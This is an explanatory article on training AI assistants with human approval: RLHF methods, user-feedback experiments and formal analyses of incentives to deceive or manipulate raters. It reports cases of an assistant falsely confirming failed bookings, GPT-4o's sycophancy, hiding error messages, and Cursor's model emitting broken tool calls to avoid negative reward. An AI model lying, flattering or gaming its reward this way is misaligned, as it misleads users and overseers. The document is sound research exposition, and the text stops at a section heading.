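# Human approval and satisfaction as training targets for AI assistants

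## How assistants are trained on human approval

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is a large language model, a system that writes text one fragment at a time, which its developers have trained further to answer requests and carry out tasks with software tools. In part of this further training, people read the assistant's answers and indicate which ones they like, and the developers adjust the model to give more answers of that kind. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Whether a person likes an answer is a subjective judgment that depends on what that person can see.

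Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to book a flight to New York, and the booking tool returns an error. The traveller sees only the chat. If the assistant reports the error, she is annoyed and presses thumbs-down, but if it confirms the booking anyway, she presses thumbs-up. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) includes this situation as one of four training environments, with a second language model playing the user. The simulated traveller tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. Her rating records her impression of the chat, so it carries no information about the ticket beyond what the chat showed her.

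### From a judgement to a changed model

Most later work builds on a method from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. They screened, hired and trained about 40 contractors and gave them detailed written instructions. The contractors first wrote good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The later stages of training started from the resulting model.

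Contractors then read a prompt with four to nine answers and ranked the answers from best to worst. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 comparisons. Rankings have an advantage over scores out of ten because people assign numerical scores inconsistently, which is the reason *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives for asking people which of two answers is better. The instructions asked contractors to infer what the prompt's author had wanted and to consider truthfulness and possible harm. When these aims conflicted during training, helpfulness to the user took priority. Two contractors agreed on a pair about 73% of the time, so the data depend substantially on who did the ranking.

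The researchers then fitted a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, to these recorded preferences. The fitting minimises

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\; E_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the contractor preferred, and $y_l$ is the one ranked lower. $D$ is the set of recorded comparisons, and $E$ is the average over them. The reward model has adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the score it gives to answer $y$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability, and the fraction in front averages over the pairs in one ranking.

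The gap between two answers' scores predicts how likely a contractor is to choose the higher-scoring one. Equal scores predict a 50% chance of either choice, a gap of 1 predicts that the contractor will choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. If the answer the contractor preferred scored one point higher, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss; if it scored one point lower, the pair adds 1.31. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the average loss. Only differences between scores affect the loss, so adding five points to every score would leave it unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point themselves, by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own written answers averaged 0. A score predicts how an answer will compare with others, but doesn't measure how much a contractor likes it.

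In the last step the assistant receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. An episode is the set of actions that share one reward in training, and for InstructGPT it consists of a single answer. No contractor reads these answers. The training maximises

$$\text{objective}(\phi) = E_{(x,y)}\left[\, r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)} \right]$$

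where $\phi$ stands for the assistant's own parameters (its weights), $\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the assistant in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model would have given it. The average now runs over prompts and the assistant's own answers to them. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets its strength. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start costs $\beta \log 10$, or about $2.3\beta$ points, which the reward model's score has to make up. (Ouyang and colleagues also used a version with one more term, which keeps the model in practice at predicting ordinary text.)

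The drift penalty stops the assistant's output from straying far from the samples the reward model was trained on, because the reward model is reliable only on answers like those. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) gives this as one of the penalty's two functions. The scheme is still in use four years after InstructGPT. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains the chat characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and it includes the same loss for a pair of answers and the same kind of drift penalty, except that the reference model changes slowly during training.

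### Four things called approval

Approval ordinarily means a person's favourable judgement of an answer or action. Discussions of RLHF also use the word for three things that come later in the training process.

A human evaluator's judgement depends on what she has observed. Scott Emmons, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, explained in an interview with Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, that RLHF optimises the reward the evaluator estimates from her observations, which can differ from the reward she would assign if she saw everything. For example, a traveller who doesn't know that a confirmation is false sincerely approves of it.

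A recorded rating is the label, click or score that represents a person's judgement in the data. Most judgements are never recorded. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on roughly 0.1% of its messages. A rating can also exist without the judgement it seems to express. For example, Williams and colleagues list among the flaws of user feedback the possibility that somebody rates answers strategically to steer the model towards harmful behaviour.

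The reward model's score is a prediction about an answer that usually nobody has rated, and it can differ widely from people's reactions, as happened at Meta. The latest reward model that Nie and colleagues describe agreed with annotators on about 75% of pairs from stored conversations and 65% of pairs from live chats, where guessing would give 50%. For the twelfth version of their chat model, the reward model they had trained on user traffic preferred the new answers to the old ones 70.7% of the time, an unusually high figure. In the test with real users, a measure of engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that it had pushed the chat model into producing answers that the reward model could not score reliably, and it now treats a preference rate above 65% as a warning.

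The last step updates the assistant's weights through many small numerical changes that make some answers more likely and others less. This is the only step that changes the assistant, and it depends on the score, the drift penalty and any other reward signals in use.

Training an assistant to maximise approval scores does not guarantee that its users will approve of it. The assistant can raise the reward model's score without getting better ratings from people, and a developer can collect better ratings from people who end up worse off.

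### Paid raters and users

Ouyang and colleagues' contractors had not written the prompts, and the researchers acknowledge that a contractor might misread what a user had intended. A paid rater follows instructions to judge an answer to someone else's request, and the answer has little effect on her own life. When a user rates an answer that was meant for her, her rating mostly expresses satisfaction, meaning how content she is with the exchange. This may differ from whether the exchange served her well, as with the traveller who is satisfied for as long as she believes the false confirmation.

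The data also come in a different shape. Users seldom see two answers side by side, so the loss for pairs does not fit. Williams and colleagues used a training method designed for single labels. Han and colleagues instead trained a reward model to estimate the probability $p$ that a message will receive a heart, by minimising

$$-\big[\,s\log p + (1-s)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

with $s = 1$ if the user left a heart and $s = 0$ if not. The arrangement has a side effect. Since $s$ is 0 for every message that got no heart, a user who was perfectly happy and did not bother to press anything goes into the data in the same way as one who was furious. Hearts are so rare that the team had to oversample them, to 10% of a million training examples. They cluster in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often leave them as a way of saying goodbye.

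Some signals can be collected without asking the user for anything. Nie and colleagues, for example, tried using whether the user wrote again within ten minutes. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) learns from the content of the user's next message. In its example, a user asks for a yes or a no, gets a full sentence, and complains. The method compares the log-probability the model assigns to each word of its own reply with and without the complaint in view, and uses the difference as the training signal. Training then lowers the probability of words that the complaint makes less likely. Such signals are plentiful but hard to use. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) mined two large collections of chat logs for implicit feedback and found that using its content helped on short, human-designed test questions but not on longer, more complex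 ones.

Williams and colleagues write that developers still want user feedback because it is free, fits their commercial interest in keeping users happy, and lets them tailor an assistant to the individual. Han and colleagues also argue for user feedback on principle, since expert annotators follow researchers' guidelines, everyday users have other priorities, and "the true objective is not to satisfy an annotator".

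### What developers reported in 2025 and 2026

Han and colleagues tested that position on Meta's chatbot. They chose hearts over other signals partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. This correlation supports using hearts to predict return visits, but it doesn't show whether those visits benefited users. The researchers then trained three versions of the assistant with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety and a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7% at the middle weight and 28% at the highest. The baseline was low, so the 28% increase was from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to about 128. The helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16% respectively. The tone became more cheerful, and the share of messages containing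 the word "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% at the highest weight, with the word appearing turn after turn in some conversations. Messages containing "bye" had received hearts about twice as often as the average message in the training data.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because of sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they like to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* states that the company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to shape its models, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and that it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A fuller account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), states that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs data. OpenAI believed that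 this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also described the thumbs signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

Nie and colleagues, on Meta's character team, were more cautious than Han and colleagues. They judged that models which predict user signals are unsuitable for direct optimisation by reinforcement learning. Users tend to skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and press it after the final answer, so a model that predicts thumbs-ups favours long answers over questions. Users also press it at the end of a chat, where thanks and flattery are common. The team therefore uses predicted thumbs-ups and predicted continuation only to help choose which sampled answers go into the training data. The main reward comes from the preferences of paid, trained annotators,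 even though the product's stated aim is user engagement.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trained its autocomplete model, Tab, by putting successive versions in front of users and learning from which suggestions they accepted. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the same approach for Composer, Cursor's programming assistant, with a new version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the assistant's edits survived in the user's code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The reward also had unintended effects. At first the team discarded any example with an invalid tool call, and Composer began to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the negative reward. At another point it asked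 clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Meta's thumbs model had discouraged clarifying questions and Cursor's reward encouraged them, so neither is strong evidence of how many questions users wanted.

A grader is whatever assigns the reward in training. It may be a person, a reward model or a program, such as one that runs tests on the assistant's code. None of these developers gives a figure for the share of training that relies on programs or AI models as graders. OpenAI says it uses reward signals "from a variety of sources", covering correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, but doesn't publish how much each counts. Jackson and colleagues come closest to giving a breakdown. They say that coding models learn primarily in simulated coding environments, with real users as a supplement, because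 a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

### The terms of the question

The training target is the quantity that training pushes up, whichever grader a developer picks. For InstructGPT, it is the reward model's score minus the drift penalty. The learned objective is what the trained system pursues, if it pursues anything. The two can differ, just as a pupil rewarded for marks may come to care about marks, chemistry, or neither.

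Learned objectives can differ in what they are about. A task-scoped objective has a success condition that concerns only the task's own inputs and outputs. The success condition of a world-directed objective is a state of the world beyond the task, and a person's state of mind counts as such a state. A separate matter is when success is settled. An objective is bounded if the end of the task or episode settles it, whatever it is about. The booking assistant might have learned any of these:

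| Possible learned objective | What success concerns | When it is settled |
|---|---|---|
| Report exactly what the booking tool returned | The task's inputs and outputs: task-scoped | End of the conversation: bounded |
| Have the traveller feel content when she rates the chat | A person's state of mind: world-directed | End of the conversation: bounded |
| Keep the traveller coming back for years | A person's conduct over time: world-directed | Years later: not bounded |

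The middle row causes trouble because it is both bounded and world-directed, and people who call a system "limited to its task" may mean either property.

Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI would arrive as a collection of AI services. In Rohin Shah's summary of Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, an AI service is a system that delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler argues that such a system has no use for long-term planning. Shah notes that reinforcement-learning agents that work in episodes count as services. InstructGPT, which gives one answer to one prompt, fits the definition easily. The definition limits how much a system delivers and how long it takes, but not what its objective is about.

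An assistant trained on approval can therefore be a service by Drexler's definition while its learned objective remains in dispute. Its training target comes from real people's judgements, which are states of the world outside the task. The assistant might still have a task-scoped objective, or its objective might be world-directed from the start. If it is world-directed, it is also unclear how much protection a bounded objective provides.

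## The case that approval-trained goals are about the world from the start

A rating records something about the rater's state of mind, which lies outside the task. The argument that approval-trained assistants have goals about the world from the start builds on this fact in four steps.

1. The training target is a fact about a person, namely how she rates an answer or how a reward model predicts she would rate it.
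2. A capable system predicts that fact by modelling the person, including what she can see and what she hopes to hear.
3. Some answers raise the rating by changing what the person believes or wants.
4. Training reinforces those answers just as it reinforces answers that raise the rating by doing the task well, because it has only the rating to go by.

An assistant that learns to pursue its training target therefore learns to pursue a state of mind in the people who rate it. This doesn't require long-term plans or the later corruption of a harmless goal. The goal can be limited to a single answer and end when that answer is rated. The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the assistant pursues its target, because a system can score well on a target without having it as a goal. The four steps and most of the formal work behind them concern what training rewards.

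### A booking assistant in numbers

Some invented numbers make the argument easier to check. Suppose the traveller's booking tool fails 20% of the time and she sees only the chat. She rates a successful booking 1, an admitted failure 0.1 and a false report of success 0.9, slightly below a real success because the confirmation has no ticket number. An assistant that always reports what the tool returned earns on average

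$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

and an assistant that reports success every time earns

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.98$$

The whole difference comes from the failed bookings, where lying earns 0.8 more. A more reliable tool narrows the average gap, but lying still earns more after an error. At a failure rate of 1%, lying earns 0.008 more on average.

The ranking changes if enough travellers find out before they rate. Suppose a share $q$ of those who receive a false report discover it in time and rate it 0. The lie's average rating is then $0.9(1-q)$, which drops below 0.1 only when $q$ exceeds 8/9, or about 89%. A thumbs-up button in the chat window would collect most ratings long before travellers reached the airport.

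How far training moves the assistant towards the lie depends on where the assistant starts. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the policy (the assistant's rule for choosing answers) that exactly maximises reward minus the drift penalty. With $\beta$ as the weight of the penalty, as in InstructGPT's objective, it is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

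The formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. Suppose the starting model lies after 1% of tool errors and the reward model's scores equal the traveller's ratings. Training then multiplies the odds of a lie by $e^{0.8/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.2$ the assistant lies after about 36% of errors, and with $\beta = 0.1$ after about 97%. A starting model with zero probability of lying would stay honest, because multiplying zero by the factor still gives zero.

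Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that training makes a trait of an answer, such as agreement with a user's false belief, more common exactly when the trait correlates positively with $e^{r/\beta}$ among the starting model's own answers. When the penalty is strong, agreement grows if answers that endorse the false belief score higher on average than answers that correct it. Optimisation only amplifies this tilt in the scores, which they trace to raters who favour answers that agree with the user. In their computational experiments, the tilt was common and predicted the direction in which behaviour drifted.

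These results support the fourth step of the argument, but Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction, a penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy and otherwise keeps the result as close as possible to that of ordinary training. Developers can apply it to any trait they can name and detect. In the booking case, they would have to know which confirmations were false, which they could learn by checking the confirmations against the tool's logs. If nobody checks, training relies on the rating alone.

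### The path from answer to rating

The lie pays because the traveller's belief lies between the answer and the rating:

$$\text{answer}\;\rightarrow\;\text{belief about the ticket}\;\rightarrow\;\text{rating}$$

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, worked out when an agent has an incentive to control a variable in the middle of such a chain. They draw a decision problem as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and which marks the agent's decision and the utility it maximises. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

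$$E_{\pi^*}\big[\,U_{X_d}\mid \mathrm{pa}\,\big]\;\neq\;E_{\pi^*}\big[\,U\mid \mathrm{pa}\,\big]$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}$ is the information the agent has when it decides, and $U$ is its utility. $U_{X_d}$ is the utility that would result if $X$ took the value that some decision $d$ would have given it, while everything else stayed as it was under the optimal policy. The definition isolates the decision's effect through $X$ and tests whether that effect matters for utility.

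In the booking case, the highest-rated answer after an error is the false confirmation, at 0.9. If that confirmation stayed in the chat but the traveller believed what an honest report would have led her to believe, her rating would fall to 0.1, assuming it depends only on her belief. The two sides of the formula differ, so the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on her belief. It has no such incentive on the ticket, because the booking has already failed by the time it answers, and its answer can't change that.

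Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram permits such an incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to the utility. The arrows alone determine whether the incentive is possible, but whether it is present depends on the numbers attached to the diagram. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot compare the strength of different incentives. They see the same structure in computer scientist Stuart Russell's hypothesis that an advanced system would manipulate its human overseer to obtain reward.

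The test also doesn't distinguish informing people from misleading them. A truthful confirmation also earns its reward of 1 through the traveller's belief, and a tutoring program's good explanation earns its reward through the student's. The chain therefore shows only that an assistant's reward depends on what somebody believes. Whether the assistant does harm by influencing that belief depends on other conditions, such as whether the rater can see the ticket.

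Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a system that picks posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. Posts change the user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system may earn more reward by showing posts that stir strong emotions if an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. They propose instead rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, so that the user's actual opinions no longer affect the reward. This works only if the model predicts what the user would click had earlier posts not changed their opinions. They suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw that post alone.

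RLHF with a fixed reward model resembles this remedy. In the last stage of training, no person's beliefs affect the score, so changing somebody's mind does not raise it. But the contractors who supplied the comparisons formed beliefs from the answers they read, so a reward model that predicts their choices well gives a high score to text that would have misled them. If the raters knew no more than the traveller does, it would still score the false confirmation near 0.9. The remedy therefore removes the reward for changing a person over a series of exchanges, but training still rewards an answer that deceives on a single reading.

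### When answers change what people want

The traveller wants a ticket both before and after the exchange. But an assistant can also change what a person wants, and then it is unclear whose judgement the rating should reflect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalises this problem. Reinforcement learning usually assumes a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rules for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. The paper adds a set of cognitive states $\theta$, covering a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the AI's actions can move the person from one cognitive state to another. The same action can then be good according to one version of the person and bad according to another.

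The main example is Bob, whom an AI system can expose to conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob rates each exposure at −100. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further exposure at +100. When the exposures stop, he returns to his natural state. No policy is best by both sets of ratings, so the developer has to decide which ratings count, and the system's best behaviour depends on that choice.

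| Whose judgement counts | Quantity the system maximises | Best policy in Bob's case |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step ("real-time reward") | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$ | Expose him, if there are at least three steps |
| Bob as he is at the end ("final reward") | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}$ | Expose him, even if there is only one step |
| Bob as he is at the start ("initial reward") | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}$ | Leave him alone if he starts in his natural state; keep exposing him if he starts as a conspiracy theorist |
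| Every Bob there could be, each comparing the policy with inaction ("ParetoUD") | Any policy that no Bob likes less than inaction and that leaves no room to please one Bob more without pleasing another less | Do nothing |

With real-time reward, the first exposure lowers the policy's total reward by 100 and the second restores it, so the policy has a net gain from the third step onward. With final reward, Bob has already been converted when he judges the exposures, including the one that converted him.

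Carroll and colleagues regard standard RLHF for language models as most similar to the final reward objective, because raters compare finished answers in retrospect. On this view, RLHF can push a model to win over the annotator by any available means, such as flattery or hiding information. They also classify RLHF as myopic, meaning that it looks only one step ahead. Both descriptions fit a system like InstructGPT, which gives one answer to a person who judges it after it has affected her. This is the best formal support for the claim that approval-trained goals are about the world from the start, because in this formal setup the incentive to influence the rater exists even with a single answer and no later steps to plan for.

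The comparison with RLHF is loose, as the paper indicates by calling the objectives similar. A contractor who ranks six answers forms a belief about them, but her values hardly change. The formalism covers her case because $\theta$ includes beliefs, but the more dramatic influence on Bob requires repeated contact with the same person. That condition fits an assistant that learns from its own users' ratings better than it fits InstructGPT. Whether real models learn to exploit such users is an empirical question, which Williams and colleagues studied in experiments with simulated users.

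A natural response is to limit how far ahead the system optimises. Carroll and colleagues identify several opposing effects of this. A shorter horizon prevents some kinds of influence, because an agent that optimises over two steps cannot learn a manipulation that takes ten. It can also mean that influence no longer increases reward, as for Bob under real-time reward. They prove a partial converse for a simple class of problems with one irreversible change in the person. If changing her yields a higher long-run average reward than any policy that leaves her unchanged, then a long enough horizon makes it optimal to change her.

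A short horizon can also hide the harm that influence does. Clickbait wins the next click but erodes the user's trust later, so a system that looks one step ahead always chooses it, while one that looks further ahead does not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Similarly, if travellers rated the booking assistant a month later, most would know they had no ticket, and lying would no longer earn it good ratings. But a month would also give the assistant more time to influence what its users think of it.

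None of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare escapes these problems. Judging everything by the person's initial preferences can still give the assistant a reason to change her. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as a poet would make him hate it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him there. ParetoUD allows only policies that every version of the person finds at least as good as having no AI system at all, and in Bob's case that leaves only inaction. The examples are deliberately simple, and they prove only that each objective can fail. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the developer knows every $R_\theta$, which strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even with full knowledge of what people would say they want.

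The mathematics does not show which influence is bad, because the same numbers can describe a case where influencing Bob looks desirable. Influence is also the main point of a tutoring program or a therapy chatbot. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) builds on the framework and treats influence on preferences as unavoidable and not bad in itself. The open question is then which changes in a person's preferences should count. If that is right, any assistant that talks to people has a world-directed objective, and having one does not by itself mean that training has failed.

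### Raters who see only part of what happened

An assistant can also profit from a rater whose wants never change, provided she sees only part of what it did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this case. A sequence of events $s$ produces observations $O(s)$, such as a log file. The rater forms a belief $B(s'\mid O(s))$ about which events $s'$ took place, and she tends to prefer the option with the higher expected value under her belief. Standard RLHF assumes that she saw everything. Instead of the true value $G(s)$ it therefore infers

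$$G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B\big(s'\mid O(s)\big)\,G(s')$$

which is how good the events look to her. Even with unlimited comparisons, RLHF ranks highest the policy with the best-looking results.

Lang and colleagues call the excess of $G_{\mathrm{obs}}$ over $G$ the overestimation error and any shortfall the underestimation error. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if, compared with the truly best policy, it increases the average overestimation error and also looks better to the rater. It shows *overjustification* if it reduces the underestimation error but also reduces true value. Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, illustrated both to Filan with an example from his childhood, when his parents told him to clean the house and he wanted to play. Sweeping the dirt under the couch was deceptive inflation. Carrying the broom through the living room so that his parents would see him working,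 while they were trying to watch television, was overjustification.

Their main theorem holds when the events fully determine the observations. If the policy that RLHF ranks best is not truly optimal, and RLHF does not rank the truly optimal policy best, then RLHF's choice must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. In one example, a rater reads the log of an assistant installing graphics software, and the assistant can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If the log doesn't mention a package, the rater may think that the assistant never tried to install it, or that the installation failed and the assistant hid the error. If she rarely suspects that errors are hidden, suppressing them gets more reward than showing them. In simulations, the learned behaviour switched from hiding errors to normal logging at exactly the predicted level of suspicion.

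The traveller's ratings fit these definitions. Suppose that a false confirmation is truly worth 0 to her and that she judges the other outcomes correctly. The lying assistant's true average is then 0.80, although its average rating is 0.98, and the honest assistant's true average is 0.82. The lying assistant's average overestimation error is 0.18 and the honest assistant's is 0, so both conditions for deceptive inflation hold. The theorem doesn't cover this case, however, because Lang and colleagues assume that the rater's observations depend on the state of the environment and not directly on what the assistant does. They explicitly exclude a system that manages somebody's money and falsely assures her that it is growing.

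*The Compliance Gap* (2026) covers a related case, where the reward depends only on the assistant's text and the user's benefit depends only on what the assistant does. Its theorem, called "RLHF Goodhart Inevitability", concludes that, on average, such training produces systems that promise to follow a procedure more often than they follow it. The name refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it. The conclusion also depends on the premise that training rewards text that sounds helpful, including promises. Without that premise, the mismatch between reward and benefit shows only that some policies could raise the reward while serving the user worse, not whether training would find them.

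The work on partial observation also weakens the second step of the argument for world-directed goals, which is that a capable system models the person. Emmons told Filan that deceptive inflation is deliberately defined without reference to the agent's internal processes. A robot that learns by trial and error to leave its owner with false beliefs counts as deceptive even if it has no representation of what the owner thinks. The harm therefore requires fewer assumptions than the four steps suggest. Evidence of the harm is also only weak evidence that the system's objective concerns a person, since a fixed habit of writing "your flight is booked" would earn the same 0.98.

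A developer can try to correct the feedback by working out what the rater believed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from an old experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the developer knows they believed the hand had grasped it, she can count their approval as a reward for grasping. In the same way, she could count the traveller's 0.9 as a reward for a completed booking rather than for the false report.

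Lang and colleagues tested this idea on four small problems with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four, and a version that accounted for the rater's limited view found it in three. In the fourth, the feedback did not contain enough information because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so ratings of that log cannot show how much the rater minds the suppression. With real people, the developer does not know the rater's beliefs. Lang and Forré show that a model of these beliefs need not be exact if it is general enough to represent the true one, and they offer a preliminary proposal to build it from large pretrained models.

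### Reasons for caution about modelling people

This repair gives the training process a better model of the rater, but some researchers would rather have powerful systems model people less. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, urged caution about advanced AI designs that use human models, meaning models of human values, thinking or behaviour, including what people approve of. Their example is an accurate machine-learning model of people's yes-or-no approval of described outcomes, which is close to a reward model.

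Kumar and Garrabrant worry most that human judgement will stop being an independent check. Suppose a very capable AI system designs the transit network for a new city. Its designers test it on made-up city data, and it produces sensible-looking plans with supporting arguments. If the system knows about transit and little about people, a plan that looks good is fair evidence of a good plan. If it learned what people approve of, the plan will look good partly because the system fitted it to the people checking it. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a student who prepares by studying past tests, where a higher score shows less about the student's knowledge of the subject. Keeping models of humans out of the system does not remove the problem entirely, because designers who reject flawed-looking plans and modify the system are also selecting for plans that get past them. Kumar and Garrabrant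 expect this pressure to be weaker, since it acts between versions of the system, while training on approval applies it throughout.

The same concern applies to approval-trained assistants when a developer trains an assistant on raters' judgements and then asks similar raters whether it has improved. If the raters cannot see the ticket, they will prefer the lying assistant in the evaluation, just as they did in training.

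Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that programming errors could do more damage in a system that contains detailed knowledge of human preferences. If a mistake reversed the sign of the system's objective, an objective about solving puzzles would be safer than one about what people want. A good psychological model of people also makes manipulating them easier, and other parties could threaten a system that accurately encodes human values in order to extract something from it. They also worry that sufficiently detailed models of people might be able to suffer, and that a system engineered to predict people might develop agent-like parts with goals of their own, though they consider the last risk small.

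They say their arguments are not decisive but are reasons for more research on approaches without human models, and they acknowledge that avoiding human models is hard. People's preferences are the obvious source of information about what would be useful, and explicit specifications usually leave out something people care about. Even a transit problem contains information about people, because people will ride the trains.

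Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who also works at DeepMind, agreed with them about manipulation but disagreed about much of the rest. He thought losing independent audits mattered far less than choosing a good training scheme. He also pointed out that a system whose plans match people's preferences must already contain some information about those preferences, which limits how independent any audit can be. He knew of only one proposed scenario in which a reversed sign would be very bad, where engineers build a general-purpose optimiser and give it a mathematical objective they can never correct, and he did not find it convincing.

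Shah's main reply was that how strong an incentive a system has to predict people depends mainly on its task, and much less on whether its feedback comes from people. A system trained to design better transistors will learn mostly about transistors, even with a person in the loop, while a system trained for sales or marketing has to learn about people. Shah thought it plausible that developers should avoid building systems for tasks close to manipulation, but he saw no reason to give up human feedback in general. The exchange also covered whether anything would change if a person gave exactly the same feedback as an automatic signal.

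The spectrum weakens the second step of the argument for world-directed goals more than the others. Predicting a rating requires a detailed model of the rater only when ratings depend on things about her that the task does not explain. In programming, whether code runs and passes its tests determines much of what a user will approve of. Approval depends more on the user in conversations about companionship, which are among those where users of Meta's chatbot most often left hearts. A general assistant uses the same weights for both, so it can use what it learns about people in one kind of conversation in the other.

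Garrabrant answered that some reasoning about people may well be safe, but that an overseer has little hope of telling it from the dangerous kind, because honest persuasion shades gradually into manipulation. The difference between a system that thinks only about transistors and one that has begun to think about its overseers is sharper, and he thought researchers might learn to detect it. When he and Shah discussed the matter again in 2021, they agreed that the type of feedback matters as well as the task. Raters reveal little about themselves if they judge only results, such as whether a transistor works, and much more if they also judge how the system reached those results. Shah guessed that judging the process too might multiply the information about humans in the training signal by ten in physics, a figure he admitted he had made up, but would add only about 1% in sales.

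## The case that an assistant can seek approval within a bounded task

An assistant can earn a better rating for a single answer by changing what the rater believes, without having any goal that extends beyond that answer. The traveller's booking assistant could try to leave her content at the end of the chat and be indifferent to everything after it. Its goal would concern a person's state of mind and still fit within a bounded task. *Reframing Superintelligence*, the 2019 report in which Eric Drexler proposed AI services, argues at length that very capable systems can have bounded goals. It also gives predictions of human approval a large role in making such systems useful.

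### Approval as something a service predicts

The report's abstract describes AI services that could come to cover almost any task, including developing new services. Concrete human goals would guide that development, and "strong models of human (dis)approval" would inform it. By such models, Drexler means systems that predict how people would react to an action or event. They could learn from the many records of people judging what others do, such as news, novels, advice columns, sitcoms, court records and works of moral philosophy. A crowd-sourced game could add harder cases by inviting participants to fool the system.

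Other AI systems would consult these predictions when choosing between plans. A planning service could drop options that people would clearly object to and include features that people expect by default. If it predicted that people would care about some consequence but couldn't tell whether they would approve, it would ask someone. In RLHF the predicted rating is the training target, whereas here it mainly screens plans that serve some other goal. (Drexler also cites work from 2017 in which a learned model of an observer's approval supplied the training signal.)

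This kind of model evaluates consequences that something else has forecast. It could predict that travellers hate arriving without a ticket even if it has no information about whether today's booking will fail. Drexler therefore expects it to catch perverse plans, whose intended results are visible in advance, but not accidents. He thinks the criteria for approval may be fairly simple for self-driving cars but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs.

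On this account, detailed knowledge of people doesn't widen a system's goal. Machine translation improves with knowledge of sport, history and human motives, but it still only turns one string of text into another. Drexler writes that Google's translation system "has no goal beyond translating a given sentence".

### Reward, bounded goals and advice

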